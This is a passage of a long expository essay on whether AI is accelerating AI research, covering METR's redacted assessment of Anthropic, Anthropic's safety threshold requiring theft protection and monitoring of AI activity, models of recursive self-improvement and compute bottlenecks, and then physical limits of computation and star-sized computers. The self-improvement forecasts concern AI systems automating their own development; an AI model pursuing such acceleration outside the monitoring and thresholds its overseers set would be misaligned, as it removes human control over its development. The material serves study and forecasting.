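METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any information that wasn't already public, and allowed METR to say that this had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR's conclusions did depend on material that Anthropic removed. The cuts covered most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent estimate and the analysis of what might slow progress down.

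Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is concerned about. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the unreleased models' scores or the claim that AI caused the improvement. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Even full publication might not settle the matter, because researchers at both organizations are unsure how to interpret the evidence they have seen.

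METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

The disagreement has practical consequences because Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all AI activity in its development work. In August, it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks they have, based on her reading of the new report.

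The speed-up may or may not have reached two. The estimate is 1.9 overall, or about 1.7 if only AI's share counts, and the confidence interval extends well to both sides of two. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the weeks after METR's report, including where the company stands in relation to its safety policy.

### Why a doubled rate isn't a self-sustaining loop

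Suppose a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If the rate then stays at 19, progress is faster than before but no longer accelerating. AI would have given research a single boost, as better laboratory equipment might. An intelligence explosion requires gains in capability to keep raising the rate of progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an acceleration as self-sustaining if AI can keep progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. Anthropic's situation doesn't fit this definition, because the company keeps acquiring computing power. METR found that this expansion hasn't accelerated, which is much weaker than finding that progress would keep accelerating if the expansion stopped.

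The model starts from algorithmic efficiency, A, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. This has improved enormously. The training needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 on one basic measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Two feedback loops affect how quickly A improves from here:

- Existing algorithms affect how hard it is to find better ones. In most industries this works against progress.
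- Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. The paper calls this the core feedback loop.

Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. They multiply the elasticities of the core loop's two links to get its strength, then add the effect of the first loop. The total plays the same role as the exponent r in the earlier growth equations, so the acceleration sustains itself if it is above 1, and growth gradually fades if it is below 1.

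For example, suppose that a 1 percent improvement in A makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, that 1 percent more capability adds 1 percent to the pace of discovery, and that the first loop contributes 0.3. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, so growth fades even though AI is helping. If the same gain in capability added 2 percent to the pace of discovery, the total would be 1.3 and growth would accelerate. Unlike r, the total can change as research proceeds, so a self-sustaining acceleration might be brief.

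From limited data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, a 9 percent gain per point compounds to a 2.4-fold increase in productivity, and a 15 percent gain to a fourfold increase. The feedback loop therefore appears too weak to sustain an acceleration, though not by a huge margin, and they think it has been getting stronger.

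The 9 percent is a rough estimate based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and METR's experience with the Slack polls suggests caution about such reports. If engineers overestimate the help, the loop is weaker than the estimate implies. Cunningham and one of his coauthors, Parker Whitfill, also work at METR, so the calculation isn't independent of METR. It appeared in September, while METR's assessment of Anthropic was still under way.

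METR's result fits the claim that the loop is strengthening, but it can't replace the 9 percent because it measures how fast capability rises, and the condition depends on how much each gain in capability adds to research. The result also doesn't give the generation time, since a doubled rate could come from each trip round the loop taking half as long or raising capability twice as much. The completion dates of Models 2 to 4 don't help distinguish these explanations, because companies can train several models at once.

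### Whether researchers can replace computers

Even if the loop is strong, an AI company could run short of computers for experiments. It can run thousands of artificial researchers, but if each needs a large computer to test an idea, they will spend most of their time waiting. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this problem is.

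The elasticity of substitution, written σ, describes how easily research labor can replace computing power. When σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, perhaps by designing smaller and more informative experiments. When σ is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress from speeding up, however many researchers there are.

Suppose a company starts with one unit each of labor and computing power, and both are equally important. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, if σ is 2, a hundredfold increase in labor alone multiplies the effective research effort by about 30. If σ is 0.5, the same increase doesn't quite double the effort, and even infinite labor couldn't more than double it. An explosion on a fixed stock of computers would then require each improvement in algorithms to make the next proportional improvement easier to find. But in that case, a constant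 number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

One estimate of σ uses the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. A simple model in which companies choose between labor and computing power gives a σ of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

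However, larger AI models need larger experiments, so the other version of Whitfill and Wu's model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its biggest AI models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

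The data aren't enough to choose between the two estimates. They include only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because the only ratio they had came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. They also assume that AI did none of the research in those years, so the estimates show how companies combined computers with human researchers, who can't be copied.

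METR found no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would be a significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. A company whose computing power is growing might also not notice a shortage that would become severe if the growth stopped. Whitfill and Wu ask about the case where computing power stops growing, which METR had no opportunity to observe.

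### From test scores to research

The index measures well-specified tasks, but much of research is deciding what to try and whether a result means anything. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capabilities, such as optimizing a program against a fixed score, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work requires. AI might improve very quickly at narrow capabilities while broad ones lag behind. The loop could stall if AI learned to make only some kinds of algorithmic improvement, or if people still had to judge which ideas are promising.

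There is evidence of such a gap at other companies. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on AI's performance on real work inside those companies. At OpenAI, the length of research task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied, and it also fell behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid self-improvement. Naam attributes the gap to the tests, which favor tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and says that METR understands the problem and is working on it.

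Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His findings are therefore compatible with METR's, since Anthropic could have doubled its pace on well-specified tasks while AI remained much less capable at messy ones. But his findings do weaken any direct inference from a steep rise in an index to machines that can run a research program by themselves.

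Several people have nevertheless extrapolated from these trends. Thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. Benjamin Todd, whom he quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's automation figures and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. Todd considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Recent forecasts have also been too cautious. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

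Forecasts from the automation figures depend heavily on the choice of curve. The share of work that Claude leads rose from about 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. If it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 51 percent in February 2027 and 100 percent about a year later. If it follows an S-shaped curve, with the odds multiplying by the same factor in each period, it will reach 92 percent by February 2027. Both forecasts assume that the tasks humans still lead are no harder to hand over to Claude than the ones it has already taken over.

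## Lloyd's one-kilogram computer and the physical limits of computing

However fast AI research becomes, the machines it produces will have finite mass, volume and energy. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated how much computing these three quantities allow. He imagined a one-kilogram, one-liter "ultimate laptop" that computes as fast, and stores as much information, as the laws of physics permit. For most of the paper he did not consider how to build it, because limits that follow from the constants of nature should hold for every technology, including ones that don't exist yet.

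### How energy limits speed

A computer works by changing state. Physicists call two quantum states orthogonal if some measurement can tell them apart with certainty. A computer's speed therefore seems to depend on how quickly a physical system can move from one state to an orthogonal one.

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that a quantum system takes at least a time h/4E to reach an orthogonal state, where h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy. A quantum state is a combination of components with definite energies, and each component oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The system reaches an orthogonal state when the components have drifted far enough out of step to cancel, which takes longer when their energies are low.

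Let p_n be the weight of the component with energy E_n. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is S = Σ p_n e^(−2πiE_n t/h), which is zero when the two are orthogonal. For every x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this inequality to each component shows that the real part of S is at least 1 − 4Et/h plus 2/π times the imaginary part. When S is zero, both parts are zero, so 4Et/h is at least 1.

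No tighter bound is possible, because a system that combines the energies 0 and 2E in equal parts flips in exactly h/4E. A system that runs through a long series of different states can change at most half as fast, about 3 × 10^33 times per second for each joule.

Earlier theorems about how fast a system can change state had used the spread of its energy instead of the average. They set no maximum speed for a system with a given average energy, because its spread can be arbitrarily large. Hans Bremermann had proposed an energy limit on computing in 1962, but Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Margolus and Levitin note that bounds like his apply to communicating bits rather than to how fast a system changes state.

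Lloyd counts all the energy in the laptop's mass, which by E = mc² is 9 × 10^16 joules. The theorem then allows 2E/πħ operations per second, or 5.4 × 10^50, where ħ is h/2π. The slower rate for long series would give half as many. Dividing the work among more components doesn't change the total, because each of a thousand components would have a thousandth of the energy and run a thousand times more slowly.

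### How entropy and size limit memory

A machine with N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits, and its entropy is also a measure of N. To find the greatest entropy of a kilogram of matter in a liter, Lloyd supposed that all of it had turned into radiation. The radiation would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin and could store 2 × 10^31 bits. He compares the result to "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". He left out other kinds of particles, but even ten thousand times as many kinds would increase the memory only tenfold.

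The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a region of radius R and energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, whatever it contains. This limit, called the Bekenstein bound, is about 10^42 bits for a kilogram in a one-liter sphere, far more than radiation with the same mass and volume can hold.

With its whole memory in use, the ultimate laptop could flip each bit about 2.5 × 10^19 times a second. Each bit could flip several billion times in the third of a nanosecond that light takes to cross the laptop's ten-centimeter width. The laptop would therefore work like an enormous number of nearly independent computers. Like a crowd of copied researchers, it would be of little use for a long step-by-step calculation.

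Compressing the laptop brings its parts closer together. Its energy stays the same, so its maximum speed does too, but the Bekenstein bound on its memory falls in proportion to the radius. At a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 meters, the kilogram becomes a black hole. A black hole holds exactly as much information as the Bekenstein bound allows, here about 4 × 10^16 bits, or 5 petabytes, so the computer has lost nearly all its memory. Each bit now takes about as long to flip as a signal takes to travel around the hole, so every bit can influence every other at each step, and the computer is fully serial.

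### Heat, errors and ordinary matter

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The basic laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state. If erasure sets a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1, the difference between the two cases must survive somewhere else. When that difference ends up in the random motion of molecules, it adds to their heat. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

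If each of the ultimate laptop's operations erased a bit at room temperature, it would give off about 4,000 times as much power as the Sun and use up its entire mass in less than a trillionth of a second. But computing doesn't require erasure. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input is always recoverable. AND loses information, because three different pairs of inputs give the output 0. A Toffoli gate avoids this by taking three bits, leaving the first two alone, and flipping the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the others, and a second application of the gate undoes the first. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any computation with reversible steps like these.

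Correcting errors still generates heat, because each correction produces a random bit that records what went wrong, and the machine must eventually get rid of it. Lloyd assumed that the laptop could radiate these bits away at its own temperature of 590 million kelvin. Even so, it would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in ten billion operations. At that error rate, it would need an energy flow of 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd takes this as a reason to run the laptop below its maximum speed.

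He also estimates what a kilogram of ordinary matter could do. It contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons carried out the operations, each bit could flip about 10^15 times a second. Getting data in and out would be a serious problem, because reading just 10^23 bits through a channel carrying a trillion bits a second would take thousands of years.

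| One kilogram in the form of | Operations per second | Bits | Operations per bit per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary matter | 10^40 | 10^25 | 10^15 |
| radiation filling a liter | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2 × 10^31 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| a black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 | 4 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^34 |

Today's chips are far from any of these limits. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a 5-nanometer transistor uses about 10^-16 joules per operation, roughly 35,000 times Landauer's minimum at room temperature. A 1,000-watt AI chip built from such transistors could perform at most 10^19 transistor operations a second. It would perform far fewer multiplications a second, because each one takes many transistors.

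Even on this generous count, the ultimate laptop is 5 × 10^31 times as fast. That is only about 105 doublings, which would take 210 years at one doubling every two years. A self-improving system that doubled its speed every month would get there in less than nine years, and would reach the limit for ordinary matter in under six. Lloyd made a similar extrapolation from the laptops of 2000 and got 250 years, but he thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last.

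### Why operations aren't intelligence

Even the ultimate laptop would take too long to solve some simple problems. Suppose someone has locked a file with a secret key, a string of random bits, and the only way to find the key is to try every possibility. If testing a key took one operation, which is very optimistic, the laptop could test 1.7 × 10^58 keys in a year, or about 2^193, enough to search all keys of up to 193 bits. It would find a 128-bit key in less than a trillionth of a second. But a 256-bit key, a common length today, would take up to 7 billion billion years, about 500 million times the age of the universe.

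More hardware barely helps, because each doubling of speed adds only one bit to the key length the laptop can search. A billion ultimate laptops working for a year could search keys of up to 223 bits.

A better method can help far more. Grover's algorithm, which runs on a quantum computer, needs only about the square root of the usual number of steps. It would reduce the search for a 256-bit key to about 2^128 steps, well within the laptop's yearly total. These steps are hard to divide among parallel processors, however, and a 512-bit key would again put the search out of reach, since it would take about 2^256 steps even with Grover's algorithm.

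Finding structure in a problem reduces the computation needed more than anything else. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, considers a learner that looks for the rule behind its data by trying programs blindly. The time this takes rises exponentially with the length of the rule. Even with the 10^120 operations that Lloyd estimates the universe may have performed so far, the learner could be sure of finding only rules of up to about 400 bits. Özkural concludes that learning has to be incremental, so that each discovery makes the next one shorter to describe. If a learner can build a 400-bit rule from ten rules of 40 bits each, it needs about 11 trillion trials instead of 10^120. The chip described above could do that in well under a second if each trial took a thousand operations.

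This works only if the learner can tell when it has part of the answer right. Designers of encryption try to keep anyone from telling whether a guess at a key is partly right, and a scientific problem might be like this too. But scientists can often check a partial theory, and a mind good at finding useful steps could beat one with vastly more hardware.

Counting operations also doesn't measure whether they accomplish anything. Lloyd describes a collision between two heavy nuclei in a particle accelerator as about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits, but these operations compute only what happens in the collision. Reilly and Lloyd count the making or breaking of a chemical bond in a living cell as an operation, and find that one human body performs between 10^20 and 10^22 of them a second, about as many as all the world's electronic computers. Nearly all of these operations are part of metabolism,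 which continues during sleep.

The limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second may be a ceiling on how fast a one-kilogram mind could think, but it doesn't measure how intelligent the mind would be. Chalmers was right to treat speed and intelligence as separate.

### Whether a fast computer needs much energy

In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) accepts the Margolus-Levitin theorem but denies that it limits the speed of computing. The theorem gives the shortest time in which a system can reach an orthogonal state. To derive a speed limit from this, Lloyd also has to assume that each operation takes the computer to an orthogonal state, and Jordan designed a quantum computer whose operations don't do this.

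Jordan's machine has one set of quantum bits for the data and another as a clock that shows how many steps of the program it has completed. The clock starts as a broad wave spread over about as many steps as the whole program has, rather than showing a single definite number as an ordinary clock would. The wave then travels along the program. When it moves forward by one step, it still overlaps almost entirely with its previous position, so the machine's state has hardly changed.

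This spread could mix finished with unfinished work, so Jordan adds idle steps before and after the program. The wave begins among the first idle steps, before the data has changed, and ends mostly among the last ones, after the computation is complete. In his example, each set of idle steps is twice as long as the program, and a measurement at the end yields a finished computation at least 88 percent of the time.

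While running a program, the machine passes through only about three orthogonal states, whether the program has a thousand steps or a billion. At any moment it's very uncertain which step the machine has reached, but the steps still happen in order. The ratio of computing speed to energy increases with program length and has no upper limit.

The speed itself may still have a limit. In Jordan's designs, the forces between the parts have a fixed strength, and a longer program needs less energy but doesn't run any faster. To raise the speed indefinitely, he would have to strengthen the forces indefinitely. He doesn't know whether some other design could avoid this requirement, or whether a machine like his could work despite noise.

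Jordan suspects that other physical limits would restore a cap, such as how closely a machine can pack its bits and how fast signals can travel between them. If neighboring bits are a fifth of a nanometer apart, like atoms in a solid, even light takes about 7 × 10^-19 seconds to pass between them.

The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepts Jordan's point that energy alone doesn't determine how fast a computer can run. Sinitsyn is more critical in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (2017). He thinks the comparison may be unfair because Jordan's machine simulates a standard quantum circuit, and the circuit unsurprisingly takes more resources than the physical process imitating it. He adds that it's unclear whether such a machine could correct its errors without using a lot of energy.

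Sinitsyn nevertheless gives his own simpler example, using a single quantum bit, which can be pictured as an arrow. The task is to read a long string of zeros and ones, divide the number of ones by 2n, and name whichever of 0 and n is *not* the remainder. If the remainder is neither, both answers are correct. Each 1 in the string turns the arrow by 1/(2n) of a full circle. A measurement can't reliably tell most of the arrow's positions apart, but it can distinguish remainders of 0 and n because they leave the arrow pointing in opposite directions. Each turn is 1/n of a complete flip, so it takes 1/n of the time with control fields of the same strength.

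An ordinary computer would have to keep an exact count throughout. Sinitsyn's device can be faster because the question is simple enough to answer without one. This makes the device a good counterexample to a universal limit, but it's hard to see how a general-purpose mind could do most of its thinking this way.

Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, points out that a system can meet the speed limit without being a useful computer. For example, a quantum system that only swings back and forth between two states can't run a program. Woods proves that general-purpose computers could in theory operate at a rate almost proportional to their power if the part that times their operations uses special quantum states. With classical timing, the rate rises only with the square root of the power. Given a hundred times as much power, a quantum-timed computer would run almost a hundred times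 as fast, and a classically timed one only ten times as fast.

Woods assumes, as Lloyd does, that each operation leaves the data in a new, distinguishable state. That's a reasonable description of today's computers, and the figure of 5.4 × 10^50 still applies to machines like them. Jordan has shown that the figure isn't a proven limit for every possible computer, but not that anyone could exceed it.

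### Could anyone program a black hole?

Even if black holes reach the limits of serial computing, they may not be usable as computers, because the event horizon would seem to trap the answer. But quantum theory predicts that black holes give off Hawking radiation and eventually evaporate. If the radiation carries information about what went in, as Lloyd thinks recent work in string theory suggests, someone could encode a problem in the matter that forms the hole and look for the answer in the radiation. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would last about 10^-19 seconds, long enough for 10^32 operations.

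The lifetime of a black hole increases with the cube of its mass. Reilly and Lloyd calculate that a black hole with the mass of the Sun would last about 2 × 10^67 years, so only very small ones could evaporate within a human lifetime. By their formula, a black hole that lasted a century would have a mass of about 330,000 tonnes and be far smaller than a proton. For the first half of that time, its radiation would look completely random.

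Errors are again a major difficulty. The total number of operations a black hole can perform in its lifetime grows with the fourth power of its mass, but the number of bits it can hold grows only with the square. Larger holes must therefore be more accurate, or they will produce more errors than they have room to record. The one-kilogram hole could tolerate roughly one error in 10^15 operations, and the hole that lasts a century about one in 10^32. Reilly and Lloyd conclude that correcting the errors of even very small black holes appears physically intractable.

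Reading a black hole's answer might be just as hard. Black holes are thought to mix up information so thoroughly that Daniel Harlow, Patrick Hayden and Scott Aaronson have compared recovering it to breaking a code. A user might need an enormous computation to find out what the black hole had computed. Lloyd helped introduce the idea of using black holes as computers, but he and Reilly find it hard to imagine how to program one even in principle.

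### Limits of nature or limits of present physics

All these results rely on current physics, so anyone who expects a superintelligence to discover better physics can object that the limits may last only as long as the theories behind them. The philosopher Carl Hempel described a similar dilemma about where physics ends. If physics is what physicists have discovered so far, its boundary is clear, but the next discovery could move it. If physics is what they will eventually discover, nobody today can say where the boundary is.

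Beenakker (2007), in *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, suggests that the limits of computing offer a way out of the dilemma. He starts from three constraints: signals can't travel faster than light, erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, and a computer with energy E can't perform more than 4E/h operations per second. Once a computer reaches these limits, he argues, no faster one can be built, so present knowledge already restricts what future physics can do. He proposes that the boundary between physics and metaphysics is the boundary between what can and can't be computed in the age of the universe.

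This doesn't escape the dilemma, because the three constraints are part of present physics. Ten years later, Jordan cast doubt on the third by arguing that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed. He based this on a closer look at what the existing theorem proves, not on a new law of nature.

Beenakker's definition also puts the boundary in a strange place. Trying every 400-bit key would take more operations than Lloyd's estimate for the whole history of the universe. Finding the key by brute force would therefore be a metaphysical matter under this definition, even though each trial is ordinary arithmetic and anyone who guessed the key could confirm it at once.

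A better response to Hempel is that some of these limits are much more secure than others. Landauer's limit would fail if nature could destroy information, which would contradict the basic equations of classical and quantum mechanics. The Margolus-Levitin theorem follows from the rule for how quantum states change over time. Its original proof left out gravity, but *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem* (2008) argues that a version of it holds for gravitating systems.

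The black-hole figures are less certain because they combine quantum theory with gravity under conditions no experiment has come close to. Lloyd says that only a theory of quantum gravity could settle whether a computer could reach those figures, even in principle. Jordan adds that under such conditions it may be unclear what it means for two parts of a computer to be near each other.

New theories in physics have generally agreed with the old ones wherever experiments had confirmed the old ones. Relativity gives almost the same results as Newton's laws for anything that moves much more slowly than light. A future discovery is therefore unlikely to remove the limits on computers that work at everyday temperatures and densities. A mind trying to get around these limits would have a better chance under conditions where present theories are untested. Instead of making its computer faster, it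 could also look for an unusual region of space-time to run it in, such as one with a path into the past. Lloyd's figures don't rule that out.

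## Minds the size of planets and stars

Lloyd's limits apply to each kilogram of matter, so one way to get more computing is to use more matter, perhaps as much as a planet contains. But signals take longer to cross a larger machine, and it has less surface area per unit of volume to shed heat. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, sketched three very large computers with these problems in mind. That year, Robert Bradbury described a fourth, made of shells of computers around a star.

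### A diamond planet, a swarm and a star of quark matter

The first of Sandberg's designs, Zeus, is a ball of nearly solid diamond with a radius of 9,000 kilometers and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. He estimates that a diamond ball would start to collapse under its own weight at a radius of about 9,760 kilometers, so Zeus couldn't be much larger. The carbon would come from the cores of giant planets or from matter lifted off stars. Fusion reactors outside the ball supply power. A surrounding shield carries the radiators and keeps out cosmic rays, which cause errors.

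Most of Zeus is optical wiring, which fills the interior. The processors form a layer only 1,350 meters deep at the surface, where they are easiest to cool. Each processor is 0.3 millimeters across, which is how far light travels during one switching step of a trillionth of a second. Only one link in a hundred goes to a distant part of the ball, but these links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors. The dimensions leave room for about 5 × 10^28 processors, although Sandberg gives the number as 5 × 10^37.

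Zeus runs at 4 kelvin, about one degree warmer than the background radiation that fills space. At that temperature its surface can radiate only about 10 billion watts of heat, the output of ten large nuclear reactors. This limits it to erasing at most 2.6 × 10^32 bits per second, or about 5,000 per processor. Since each processor takes a trillion steps per second, no more than one step in 200 million could erase a bit, and the rest would have to be reversible.

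Uranos, the second design, is a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most or all of a star's light. It is a swarm of separate objects, because a rigid shell would be unstable. The objects orbit at the Earth's distance from the Sun and range from solar collectors hundreds of kilometers wide to microscopic repair machines. Sandberg assumes that the swarm converts 30 percent of the sunlight into useful power and runs at 395 kelvin. It could then erase about 3 × 10^46 bits per second, roughly a hundred trillion times as many as Zeus. Sandberg's own figure is about a quarter of this, because he understates the available power. He suggests putting colder machines like Zeus in orbit outside the swarm as archives.

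Chronos, the third design, packs the mass of about 250,000 Suns into a ball of quark matter with a radius of 100 kilometers. It wouldn't work, because that much mass becomes a black hole once its radius is below about 740,000 kilometers. Sandberg relies on rotation to hold the ball up, but such a small body couldn't spin nearly fast enough. His alternative, a group of much smaller balls orbiting one another, avoids the problem and would also be easier to cool.

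### Bradbury's nested shells

*Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) describes a set of computer shells around a star, named after Russian nesting dolls. The innermost shell runs on starlight and gives off heat, which powers a larger, cooler shell outside it. That shell's heat powers the next, and so on, until the last shell is barely warmer than the space around it. Like Uranos, each shell would consist of many separate orbiting machines.

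In a mailing-list message, *Reversible computing & MBrains* (1999), Bradbury explains that different materials suit different shells. Computers made of titanium carbide or diamond could work close to the star, while superconducting ones might be better further out. Each shell orbits as close in as it can without overheating, which keeps signal delays short. He expects radiators and cooling fluid to make up most of the mass, and the computers only a small part.

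Bradbury was replying to Wei Dai, a computer engineer, who objected that the layers would heat one another. Dai proposed instead that a single very cold sphere do the computing reversibly and send unneeded bits elsewhere to be erased, perhaps near black holes. A black hole with the mass of the Sun is colder than a ten-millionth of a kelvin, so in principle it is an excellent place to dump heat. Bradbury found the proposal very interesting but probably hard to carry out. He also argued that a single sphere would use up its power pumping coolant, and that his own shells wouldn't heat one another because they radiate only outward.

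Other proposals use material that stars themselves supply. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a proposal by Laughlin, Adams and colleagues to compute with the carbon-rich matter that condenses in the winds of aging giant stars over thousands of years.

### When a large computer is one mind

The table gives the time light takes to cross systems of different sizes. The last column shows how long the crossing would seem to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, the ratio Good had in mind.

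| System | Time for light to cross | Delay at a million times human speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | 42 milliseconds | 12 hours |
| Jupiter | half a second | 5.5 days |
| shell with the radius of the Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 32 years |
| galaxy | 100,000 years | 100 billion years |

Sandberg compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time one part takes to complete a single step. In the human brain the two are roughly equal. Crossing Zeus takes as long as tens of billions of steps, and crossing Uranos takes as long as nearly a quadrillion. He estimates that a mind like ours, running at normal speed, could be about 30,000 kilometers wide before delays slowed it down, so it could fill the Earth but not Jupiter. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 30 meters.

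A larger mind could stay synchronized by thinking more slowly. His later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that a computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometers could take about 25 steps per second if each step lasted long enough for a signal to cross the computer. By the same rule, a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun could take about 87 steps a day, and a galaxy-wide mind could have taken about 138,000 steps since the Big Bang. Signals in a human brain take up to a tenth of a second, so a person could take the same number of steps in under four hours.

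However, parts of a mind can act without waiting for all the others. The whole human brain takes hundreds of milliseconds to act, but its lower-level systems handle most perception and movement faster. Sandberg conjectures that a much larger mind could have more such levels, with fast local systems doing routine work and slow global ones setting the direction. From the top level, the whole mind might seem to act in real time.

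Whether this is one mind or a society depends largely on what the parts do between messages. If a region of the shell only analyzes data and waits for a decision, it resembles the visual system in a brain. If it can form its own goals and revise its plans, it is more like a person. Two such regions on opposite sides of the shell, thinking at a million times human speed, would wait what felt like 63 years for a reply to a message. Even if they started as exact copies, they would have very different memories by then. They could still cooperate, as people in different countries do, but it would be strange to call them one mind.

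There is no exact delay at which one mind becomes two. Sandberg points out that people still experience themselves as unified after surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of their brains. This makes his conjecture more plausible, but also suggests that feeling unified is weak evidence of being unified. In *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, Tegmark (2014) lists four principles that might distinguish conscious matter. One is integration, which roughly means that a conscious system can't consist of nearly independent parts. If so, a fast shell might contain many conscious minds without being one itself.

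A larger mind therefore depends more on the structure of space-time. Sandberg mentions wormholes, tunnels that connect distant regions, as a way to keep internal delays short even in a mind spread across the universe. But wormholes would probably need large amounts of negative energy, and nobody knows whether they can exist.

### Colder computers need larger radiators

The Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts is enough for about 1.3 × 10^47 bit erasures per second at 300 kelvin. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 30 kelvin could erase ten times as many bits with the same power. But the heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so the colder computer needs 10,000 times the radiator area. If the radiator is a sphere around the Sun, its radius must be 100 times as large, and light takes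 100 times as long to cross it.

| Temperature | Radius, in Earth–Sun distances | Bit erasures per second | Time for light to cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 393 K | 1 | 1.0 × 10^47 | 17 minutes |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 1.3 × 10^47 | 28 minutes |
| 100 K | 15 | 4.0 × 10^47 | 4.3 hours |
| 30 K | 171 | 1.3 × 10^48 | 2 days |

Sandberg also allows for the background radiation, which sets the lowest temperature a passively cooled computer can reach until the universe cools further. In his model, the best temperature for a shell around the Sun is 6 kelvin. The shell's radius would be about 4,500 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and light would take 52 days to cross it. By his formula, it could erase about 3.5 × 10^48 bits per second. That is 27 times as many as the shell at 300 kelvin, but it would need about seven million times the area. He dismisses it as far too large to be practical.

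The best temperature depends on whether energy or surface area is scarcer. A colder computer can erase more bits with a fixed amount of energy, but a hotter one can erase bits faster with a fixed surface area, because the heat it can radiate rises faster with temperature than the energy needed for each erasure. At 300 kelvin, Zeus could erase about 600,000 times as many bits as at 4 kelvin, but it would need more than twice as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun.

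Heat also has to travel from the inside of the computer to its surface. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a solid ball that cools only by radiating and can run as hot as 3,600 kelvin. If it produces 100 watts per cubic centimeter, somewhat more than chips of the time did, its radius can't exceed 29 centimeters. At the power density of a human brain, the limit is two kilometers.

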